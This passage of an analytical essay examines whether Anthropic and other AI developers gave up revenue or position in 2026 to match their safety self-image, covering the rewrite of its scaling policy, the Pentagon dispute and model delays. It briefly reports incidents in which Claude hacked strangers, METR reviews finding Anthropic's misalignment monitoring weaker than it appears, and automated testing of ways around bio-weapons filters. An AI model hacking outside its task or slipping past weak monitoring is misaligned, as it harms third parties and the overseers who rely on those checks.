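Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the new research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. It also promises "a significant effort" to match any rival's better safeguard that it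 could adopt at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay to do so. None of these promises covers a close race against a careless rival, when pausing would hurt the company most.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April 2026 it added that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic goes slightly further and says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments don't cover. Every company is free to pause, so the wording is reassuring but promises very little.

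### Anthropic's reasons

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said its original plan had worked only in part. The RSP had pushed Anthropic's staff to build the ASL-3 filters, which the company switched on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on the idea. Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the thresholds turned out to be too ambiguous for that, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

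The safeguards for later levels looked too difficult for a single company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged its highest security level "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the later levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's intent.

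The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is about collective action. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME more bluntly that he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

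The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how close the rivals are and how much a pause would influence them. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and might have stirred others to act, as Anthropic hoped in 2023. Amodei also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. When Anthropic justifies going ahead by pointing to its rivals, version 3.0 requires it to compare their safeguards with its own, set out the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to encourage regulation. It doesn't have to estimate how much its progress speeds those rivals up. Such an estimate would be difficult, but leaving it out also lets the company avoid an uncomfortable figure.

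### A reason not to find danger

The other reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, is that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety efforts (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). Williams and Freund describe one way the requirements could have biased the company's judgement. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force a pause, staff had a reason not to declare it. They wouldn't have to lie, because the evidence was usually vague enough to support the answer they preferred.

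By early 2026 Anthropic could not establish whether the biological risk from its models was high or low. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. Research automation raised the same difficulty. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic stated that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for research automation, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

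This is very close to the routine reading of the claim about states. Staff run the tests, conclude that the model is below the threshold, and carry on. The procedure still reassures them after it has stopped distinguishing safe models from dangerous ones. Vaughan found the same weakness at NASA, which grounded the shuttle for clear faults but kept flying it with ambiguous ones. A rule that requires a halt only when someone is sure a threshold has been crossed will rarely lead to one if nobody can be sure.

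Unlike NASA, Anthropic published its doubts. It also wrote a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, although it had determined that it didn't have to, and it says it put the stricter safeguards in place in unclear cases. But it describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, so we can infer little from this caution about what it would have done if being cautious had required a pause.

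Anthropic's remedy was also peculiar, because it reduced the penalty for crossing a threshold but left its own executives to judge whether one had been crossed. It could instead have kept the penalty and given that judgement to outsiders with no stake in the answer. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, and people within Anthropic's governance decide whether both conditions hold.

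If the old penalty was discouraging declarations, Anthropic should have become readier to make them after February 2026. The record since then gives little sign of this. In April it specified that AI would have to double the overall rate of progress to meet the threshold, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not count. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were speeding research up dramatically while other factors held the overall pace steady. Anthropic's explanation is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which is hard to define, but both times it chose the reading that is harder to meet. In November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed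 the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR may simply read uncertain evidence differently, but the new policy is still ambiguous, as the old one was.

### Did Anthropic ever bind itself?

Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the RSP, and that the text expressly allowed it to withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. He concedes that people could easily take the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that "Anthropic is responsible for that."

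Critics think this concession understates the problem, because staff had actively encouraged the impression that the promise was binding. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, published an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. The summary of version 2.2 opened with the commitment not to train or deploy, but the exception was in a footnote. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it, and they report that some people now trust its other commitments less.

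People also had reason to rely on the promise. Anthropic used its reputation for responsible practice to recruit, and eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks. The company therefore gained much of the promise's benefit, in staff and influence, before it had to give anything up. A commitment that a company can revise may still be useful if others get a warning and a chance to object. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, but version 3.0 took effect on the day it was announced.

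Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the company now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models, since it promises only to make a good argument and decides for itself what counts as one. This is slightly overstated because Anthropic still commits to keeping the ASL-3 safeguards, but he is mostly right about dangers beyond those that ASL-3 addresses.

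The two GovAI writers started out with a negative view and became more favourable. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which would make it fall behind; keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that each new model added only a little risk; or drop the promise openly and offer something else. They preferred the third option. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they felt they had lost less than other critics did. Arguably, Anthropic could also have kept the promise and let outside reviewers decide when the exception applied. That would have dealt with the temptation directly, though it would have done nothing to stop Anthropic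 from falling behind.

### Does self-image explain the decision?

A company rigidly attached to its defining routine should have kept the pause commitment. Anthropic had been the first to publish such a policy and had built much of its public identity on it. Yet Karnofsky pushed for the change for about a year, and the company then published an account of what had not worked. Mitzen expects a rigidly attached actor to avoid such debate. By her test, Anthropic's attachment was flexible, and the prediction that it would keep the commitment out of rigidity was wrong.

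A defender of the theory could reply that the promise was never a routine, because nothing in Anthropic's published record shows that it ever stopped training a model under the RSP. Its staff habitually tested models, compared the results with thresholds and wrote reports, and they continued to do all of that. Similarly, Mitzen's waiter kept his daily work and gave up the acting career he hardly practised. The parallel fits, but an explanation based on cost predicts the same outcome, because writing a report costs far less than stopping training.

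Steele's version doesn't explain the decision any better. On his account, shame should have made Anthropic's leaders bring their conduct into line with their story, but they revised the story before their conduct could contradict it. Neither of Steele's measures would show much, because the revision closed the gap between story and conduct in advance, and Karnofsky accepts responsibility for an impression the company gave without expressing regret about the decision.

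One can also argue that Anthropic protected a different self-image, that of the careful company at the front. This argument would carry weight if someone could have made it before 24 February 2026, and to a fair extent someone could. The Race to the Top was part of the RSP's rationale from the start, and Claude's constitution, with its "calculated bet", came out shortly before version 3.0. Since October 2024, the exception had also allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards and stay in the race if a careless rival forced the choice, so one could already see that Anthropic might give up some care to stay at the front.

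However, anyone forecasting from that clause would have expected Anthropic to wait until a rival passed a threshold without protection and then use the exception. Anthropic instead removed the promise beforehand. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stood still while others pressed on, "has not yet arisen". The reply was available in advance, but it didn't predict whether Anthropic would keep the promise. The same documents also contained the promise itself, so a believer in the theory could have cited them just as easily if Anthropic had kept it.

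The collective-action explanation is more specific. Each developer might prefer a world in which everyone pauses to one in which nobody does, and still lose by pausing alone. A company in that position should withdraw promises that would put it at a disadvantage if it alone kept them, keep those that wouldn't, offer to be careful if others are, and ask governments to bind everyone. Version 3.0 closely matches the first three expectations. On the fourth, Williams and Freund complained in early 2026 that Anthropic advocated regulation less than its own reasoning called for. Anthropic has since moved in the direction they wanted, saying in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments need a larger role. OpenAI has emphasized caution less in describing itself but has a comparable exception for when rivals are careless, so competitive pressure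 evidently produces such clauses even without Anthropic's self-image.

Competition already existed in 2023, so the explanation also has to account for the timing. By 2026 models were approaching thresholds whose safeguards no company could afford alone, and the hoped-for government action hadn't come. In the decision model, a careful company needs a w of 1.4 before it will delay a release, and competition for customers raised that to 2.9. A company with a w of 2 would sincerely promise to pause under the easier conditions and withdraw the promise under the harder ones, even though it cared about its self-image as much as before.

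Collective action can also be a convenient excuse, because a company that makes its money from frontier models will welcome any argument against stopping. In February 2026, Anthropic could have made the same rewrite out of concern for the public or for revenue. These motives would lead to different choices if Anthropic built a highly capable model well ahead of everyone else. It could then earn the most by releasing quickly, but version 3.0 would require it to wait until it could show that the risk was contained. A long delay would be good evidence that the company meant what it wrote. Anthropic may never face this test, since it only has to wait if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close.

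### How the replacement has worked

The Risk Reports have drawn more public criticism from outsiders than the pause commitment did. In the first, published with version 3.0, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. When METR published that review in May, together with an updated one, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

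Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models up to mid-July and raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

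METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. Anthropic also gave METR extensive unpublished data for the November review of automated research. A company interested only in looking careful would hardly have invited, and then allowed, criticism this severe.

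But the RSP does not require Anthropic to delay a model, or even to change its methods, when reviewers find its evidence inadequate. The reviewers resemble the committee in the decision model, whose advice nobody has to follow, except that METR publishes its advice and Anthropic has to expect embarrassment. It is hard to predict how embarrassing a bad review would be when few readers can judge the dispute. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is too early to talk of auditing, because companies don't yet make structured claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute.

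Anthropic has strengthened one check on itself and weakened another. In April it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Until July it shared unredacted Risk Reports with all regular staff. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version, citing the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. This weakens a safeguard that GovAI had counted in the policy's favour, because employees can't object to passages they haven't seen.

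The Roadmap's goals are not commitments, but Anthropic keeps a public log of them. It finished one ahead of schedule by building an automated system to look for ways around its biological-weapons filters and comparing it with the outsiders it pays to find such flaws. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and it took a day or two, while the human contest had taken weeks or months. A project on extreme security was delayed from May to September and then left out most of the planned work on physical protection.

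The most revealing entry concerns a retired goal, under which Anthropic had set up a check of its training data against Claude's constitution. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company stopped running the check routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Staff who mainly wanted to feel careful would have had good reason to keep a check that turned up no new problems, so this counts against the routine reading. But the check may have found nothing new because it was weak, and Anthropic admits in the same entry that it tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended.

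In October 2026 Anthropic added a goal about the pace of AI development. By 15 January 2027 it will publish options for policymakers who want to influence that pace, particularly if AI systems begin to improve themselves, or explain why it decided not to. Amodei's November essay has already outlined speed limits as a principle for legislation. The planned paper would set no limit on Anthropic itself, and *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported early in November that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. A company might behave this way because it believes that only a common rule can slow the race, or because it would rather not slow down. But later in November Anthropic delayed the release of its next model by six weeks, and Amodei may extend the delay in January, according to *Anthropic announces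 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

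## When have AI developers paid a price to stay true to their self-image?

The clearest case is Anthropic's refusal, in February 2026, to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had reason to think the refusal could cost it billions of dollars, and it refused in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause. The company-survival reading depends on decisions like this. Most of the other choices that Anthropic describes as sacrifices involved smaller losses or had motives that are harder to separate, and its rivals have made few choices that seemed likely to bring large losses at the time.

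The losses a company expected matter more here than the losses it suffered. A loss it didn't foresee isn't a sacrifice, and a company that risked ruin still took that risk even if it later prospered.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The private emails that followed are among the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. Amodei explained to Under Secretary Emil Michael, the department's negotiator,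 that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not been written with AI surveillance in mind.

On 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of the RSP took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and would stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to comply. Amodei replied publicly on the 26th that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military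 contractor could do business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued on 9 March. The dispute went to two courts because the department had relied on two statutes (law firm A&O Shearman, *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*). In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In Washington, an appeals court declined in April to suspend the second designation (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, 2026). On 25 September the same court upheld that designation by two votes to one (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse thought the court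 would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The two courts disagree about what the government was punishing. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. Lin found that the government was really punishing Anthropic for speaking out. She noted that the department had accepted the same restrictions for two years and praised Claude throughout, and that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here". If she is right, the government punished Anthropic for the same publicity that wins a company admirers when it refuses, and a quiet refusal might have lost it only the contract.

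### What the refusal cost

The agreement brought in at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic's revenue in February was running at about $14 billion a year, according to Particle News. Hegseth's threat put much more revenue at risk. Anthropic told the California court that if all the measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. Even a $3 billion loss would have been about a fifth of annual revenue at February's rate.

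The losses the company could document by August were modest. More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted it in alarm. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and agencies from the Treasury to NASA had cut off at least some access. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. But by the time Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus, a few months after the dispute, its annualized revenue had reached $47 billion. It passed $65 billion in July, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. These figures show little clear sign of harm from the Pentagon's punishment, though they are extrapolated from a recent stretch of sales and may include some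 cloud revenue that Anthropic's rivals leave out.

The March injunction reduced worries that customers outside defence would treat Anthropic as "an industry pariah", according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. Amodei could not have counted on an injunction when he refused. The political damage has lasted longer. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as isolated in nearly every major policy fight.

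### Was it self-image?

An outsider could have said in advance which choice was out of character here, unlike with the RSP rewrite. The usage policy for the department had always contained the two limits. In an essay that January, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies. Before Anthropic had answered, Platformer argued that giving in would let the Pentagon use Claude to build the kind of systems that the company's founders wanted to prevent.

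The private emails are even better evidence. They show Anthropic defending the same two limits in December, before newspapers were covering the talks, so it was not simply trying to impress the public. In the lawsuit, it argued that dropping them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That closely matches the motive described by scholars of ontological security, but a company in court has every reason to describe its motives nobly. The emails from before the lawsuit are mostly about how the models behave and what they get wrong.

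Collective action explains the end of the pause commitment well, but it explains this case poorly. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, so refusing would hand the work to a company with fewer scruples rather than prevent the surveillance or the weapons. Anthropic's leaders gave that same outcome as their reason for no longer promising to pause.

One possible explanation for the difference between the two decisions is what Anthropic risked in each. A long pause would have lost it its place at the frontier, while losing the government as a customer would have cost it money but left it free to train the next model. Another possible explanation is that many people feel more responsible for what they do than for what they fail to prevent, so they can feel blameless if they refuse to build something, even if somebody else builds it. On either explanation,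 Anthropic seems willing to give up revenue for its self-image but much less willing to give up its position, though this is based on only two decisions.

The refusal is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. Amodei may have thought Hegseth was bluffing, since one of his threats implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military and the other that it was indispensable. Anthropic's limits may also have been less absolute than they sounded. Michael has testified that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the department could call them in real time to request an exception. Giving in could also have driven away researchers, who may be harder to replace than a defence contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that the people it wants to hire were on its side.

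But Anthropic also held its position after Trump and Hegseth had carried out the threat. It announced that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change that position, and it went to court. If Anthropic had only been calling a bluff, it would have had good reason to settle at that point. It did keep negotiating, and nobody can say which side would have changed its position if the talks had lasted another week. With that reservation, this is the best evidence for the company-survival reading in the record of any AI developer.

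### Giving up part of a lead

Anthropic once gave up some of its competitive position by keeping its most capable models off general sale in the spring of 2026. It had these models, which it calls Mythos-class, in February. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which let a small group of partners use them for cyber defence. It made them generally available only in June, once it had better safeguards against hacking. Amodei later wrote, in a post that Constantin quotes, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

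How much Anthropic lost depends on what it could otherwise have sold. Demand was already straining its supply of computing power so much that it rented a large data centre tied to Elon Musk's operations. A company that struggles to serve its existing customers loses less by holding back a new model. Anthropic also kept using the models itself, so its engineers still had whatever help they gave. But leads in this business are short. In October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. If the lead in that skill lasted about eight months, ordinary customers could not buy the model for half of that time.

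The partners gained time to repair their software, and rivals gained time to catch up. Anthropic gained a favour to offer a government that had just blacklisted it, because access to Mythos was scarce. It had few other favours to offer. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump's order, Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it.

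A purely commercial company might also have delayed Mythos, for fear of liability if people used it to break into banks. So the delay is explained about as well by ordinary prudence as by a careful self-image.

An earlier decision shows why we have to distinguish what a developer expected to lose from what it actually lost. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT and became widely known. Holding Claude back may have been the most expensive act of restraint in Anthropic's history. But hardly anyone in 2022, including people at OpenAI, foresaw how many people would want a chatbot, so Anthropic's leaders probably didn't think they were giving up much.

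### Nine lapses and nine sacrifices

In October 2026, Amodei had to defend this whole record after someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. On October 19, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that the company's response to critics was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, and listed nine things that seemed at odds with what Anthropic says about itself. Amodei replied on October 21 with his own list of nine costly decisions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both lists.

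Four of Calvin's items concern speed: a team designing custom chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research, and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks. Two concern weaker rules, namely version 3.0 of the RSP and a separate compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal use. The last three concern Anthropic's conduct in Washington. It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later backed away from that claim. It commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Its draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law.

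Amodei regarded the first four as ordinary business and defended the two rule changes as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better, and took responsibility for them. As counterexamples, he cited the Pentagon dispute, the Mythos delay, strict filters against biological weapons, and the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled firms. He also cited support for California's AI safety law SB 53 and for export controls, an essay urging regulation, detailed public reports, and a recent 5 per cent stock contribution to a public benefit fund.

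Some of these nine items are stronger evidence than others. Two could also benefit Anthropic, since export controls hold back Chinese competitors and a state safety law requires rivals to do some of what Anthropic already does. The stock contribution may be very large, since 5 per cent of the company would have been worth about $48 billion at its spring valuation of $965 billion, but giving shares away does not require anyone to build AI differently. The biological filters are stronger evidence because they annoy paying customers every day. Biologists joke about how strict they are, and Amodei says rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic. He also observed that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for every item. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act as it did.

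Together, the two lists pose a problem for the theory that neither poses alone. In the decision model, staying in character is worth 2w to a company. If Amodei put the chance of a government-wide ban at one in three and the loss at $3 billion, refusing had an expected cost of $1 billion, so w was at least $500 million. A company with so large a w should hardly ever act out of character to save a small sum. Yet telling Congress the plain truth about the hacking incidents would have caused Anthropic some embarrassment and cost it very little money.

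Perhaps these were just errors. In a company of thousands, whoever drafted the letter may never have thought of it as a test of character. Amodei suggested as much when he treated some rate of mistakes as normal. Another possibility is moral licensing, in which people feel that their good conduct entitles them to a lapse. Amodei did argue that the costly decisions "far outweigh" the lapses. But Calvin had started that comparison, and a defence written afterwards can't show that anybody at Anthropic felt entitled to a lapse beforehand. The simplest conclusion is that self-image strongly influences the decisions that Anthropic's leaders recognise as defining, but has only a weak influence on everything else.

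### November 2026

Pressure on Anthropic grew in the month it went public. On 18 November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, staff and the public while it weakens its pledges and races to build AI that improves itself. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". They include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, and Guillaume Verdon, best known for urging faster technological progress. Such a varied group rarely agrees on a public statement, though a few of the signatories also have competing businesses.

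Anthropic's shares began trading on the 19th. More than a hundred protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters that day, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to them. On the 30th, Amodei announced that the company would delay its next model. The shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened.

News reports differ on what Anthropic put off. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote for CNN that the company had paused general release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei's essay announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next-generation model, with a possible extension in January. Nolan's headline also refers to release, and a model that starts training late will probably come out late. But holding back a finished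 model loses sales at once, as it may have done with Mythos, whereas delaying training gives up the uncertain benefits of a model that doesn't exist yet.

#### Did critics shame Anthropic into it?

At first sight, the events of November resemble Steele's tsunami case, in which criticism stung American officials into offering more aid. Critics called Anthropic unsafe on November 18, and twelve days later it did something safe.

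The details fit this explanation less well. In Nolan's paraphrase, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work "in recent months", before it began moving more than a hundred others. He had already proposed slowing frontier AI development in an essay earlier in the autumn. Reassigning that many people, including several senior leaders, takes planning, and most of that planning probably came before the statement. Criticism over a longer period may well have mattered. Coxon had resigned by September, several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and Calvin's list appeared in October. But an explanation that can include half a year of criticism would fit a delay in almost any month.

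The signatories urged everyone else to reject Anthropic, and weren't really trying to shame the company into better conduct either. This is closer to Mitzen's view than to Steele's, because Mitzen holds that a self-image needs recognition from other people, and the signatories were withdrawing theirs. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had also signed the statement, made a purer attempt at shaming on the day of the listing. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written as So8res (2026), he judged the company by its leaders' own worldview. He argued that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence because others would do it worse has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make this seem necessary.

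Shaming explains another passage in Amodei's essay much better than it explains the delay. In 2025 he had publicly fought a plan to stop states from regulating AI. The bill that leaked in October would have overridden a good deal of state law, and critics attacked it for that. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's new position, that any federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling". The company had a published story, departed from it, was criticized for doing so and then returned to it, in the order that Steele's account requires. The words "primarily" and, later in the same passage, "in most areas" still leave some room for overriding states. The correction was also easy to make, as was the first extra $20 million for the tsunami.

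#### Risk and strategy

Amodei presented the delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident. But rumours circulated that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. The company hasn't confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown. If they were true, the delay would look much more like a response to danger than an expression of character.

Amodei also describes the delay, along with Anthropic's other voluntary steps, as "a demonstration of our belief in" the five principles he wants Congress to adopt. Anthropic will start with a trial in which it waits 14 days before letting a significantly more powerful model help to build its successor. Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

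A different explanation was published the day before the announcement, so it carries more weight than most. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argued that the company's conduct revealed a plan to race to the most capable AI it thought it could control, then "pause to burn its lead on alignment research", and then finish. On this account, the pause is a stage in a plan for winning and has nothing to do with shame. The forecast is good in outline, but it doesn't say when the pause should come, and Amodei never said that the next model would be at the limit of what Anthropic can control. CA23 also expected the company's lead to be less than a month when the time came. If Anthropic's lead in November was that short, a six-week delay could use up all of it, and would be a bigger sacrifice than critics acknowledge.

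#### What the share price can show

The 7 per cent rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, so it is hard to present the announcement as a great sacrifice by shareholders, at least in the short run.

It proves little beyond that, because an opening price reflects everything investors have learned since the last close. On that Monday, this included the encryption rumours and a plan for federal legislation. If the rumours had lifted the shares by 10 per cent and the delay had lowered them by 3, they would still have opened about 7 per cent higher. The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks, and prices tend to swing widely while investors work out what a newly listed company is worth.

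Investors may have liked the delay for different reasons. Some may have thought it lowered the chance of a ruinous accident. Others may have concluded that a model which needed such precautions must be very powerful, and bought the shares for that reason. More importantly, the share price can't show why Amodei made the decision, because he made it before he knew how the market would react. If he expected the shares to fall, he was willing to accept that loss, even though it didn't happen.

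### What other developers have given up

The Pentagon dispute also allows a comparison between companies, because OpenAI, Google and xAI had received agreements the same size as Anthropic's in July 2025. Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but he was bargaining at the time. OpenAI did announce some safeguards with its deal, though Amodei dismissed them in a memo to his staff as "safety theater". Still, under much the same pressure, one company, Anthropic, took a public stand and accepted the penalty. If only profit mattered, the companies would probably have behaved more alike.

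Other developers have also held back products or turned down work. These are some of the better-known cases.

| Company and choice | Cost the company could expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018: let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage lapse and withdrew from bidding on a cloud contract | A share in work worth up to $10 billion, if it won | Microsoft won the cloud contract, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 |
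| OpenAI, 2019: held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 | Very little, as it had no product to sell | Released it nine months later |
| Google, 2021–22: kept its chatbot LaMDA from general release | Unclear, as no market for chatbots existed yet | OpenAI launched ChatGPT first |
| OpenAI, 2022–23: spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before release | Half a year of sales and some of its lead | Released it in March 2023, still ahead of rivals |
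| Meta, 2023: did not release its speech generator Voicebox | Little, as it was a research project | Published the research without the model |
| OpenAI, 2025: postponed a free open-weight model for more safety tests | Little direct revenue | Released it in August, a few weeks later |

Most of these choices required the companies to give up little at the time, and several protected a reputation. Google's executives worried that a chatbot that invents facts would harm a company people trust for answers. The nearest equivalent to the Mythos delay is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-4 for some months. OpenAI emphasises caution less than Anthropic does, so developers with rather different self-images have delayed strong models.

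The closest parallel to Anthropic's refusal is Google's conduct in 2018. In a letter, thousands of employees told Google's leaders that the company should not be in the business of war and reminded them of its old motto, "Don't be evil". Google then promised, in a set of published principles, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. When it withdrew from bidding for the cloud contract, it said it could not be sure the work would fit those principles, but also that it lacked some of the necessary certifications. Most observers expected Amazon to win. The employees' appeal to Google's self-image seems to have worked, but at a time when Google earned nearly all its money elsewhere.

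In February 2025, when AI had become central to its business, Google removed its promise about weapons and surveillance. That December, its Gemini models became the first on GenAI.mil, the military platform for which the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to give up its restrictions. Anthropic's refusal is less than a year old, whereas Google kept its promise for more than six years before removing it.

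## Does wanting to be the leading lab push developers to take more risk?

Developers take more risk when a rival threatens their position. OpenAI and Google have both rushed their safety checks to respond to a competitor, and after falling behind, Meta retreated from a principle it had publicly defended. But each company also had a lot of money at stake, and a model of racing that leaves out self-image predicts nearly everything they did. Explanations with and without self-image differ mainly in what they predict a company will do when offered a safe way out of the race. Developers began discussing such offers seriously only in the autumn of 2026, and none of the offers so far is binding.

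### How a rivalry could become worth protecting

People at AI developers describe their situation much as Mitzen describes two states in a security dilemma. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone as AI begins to automate AI research.

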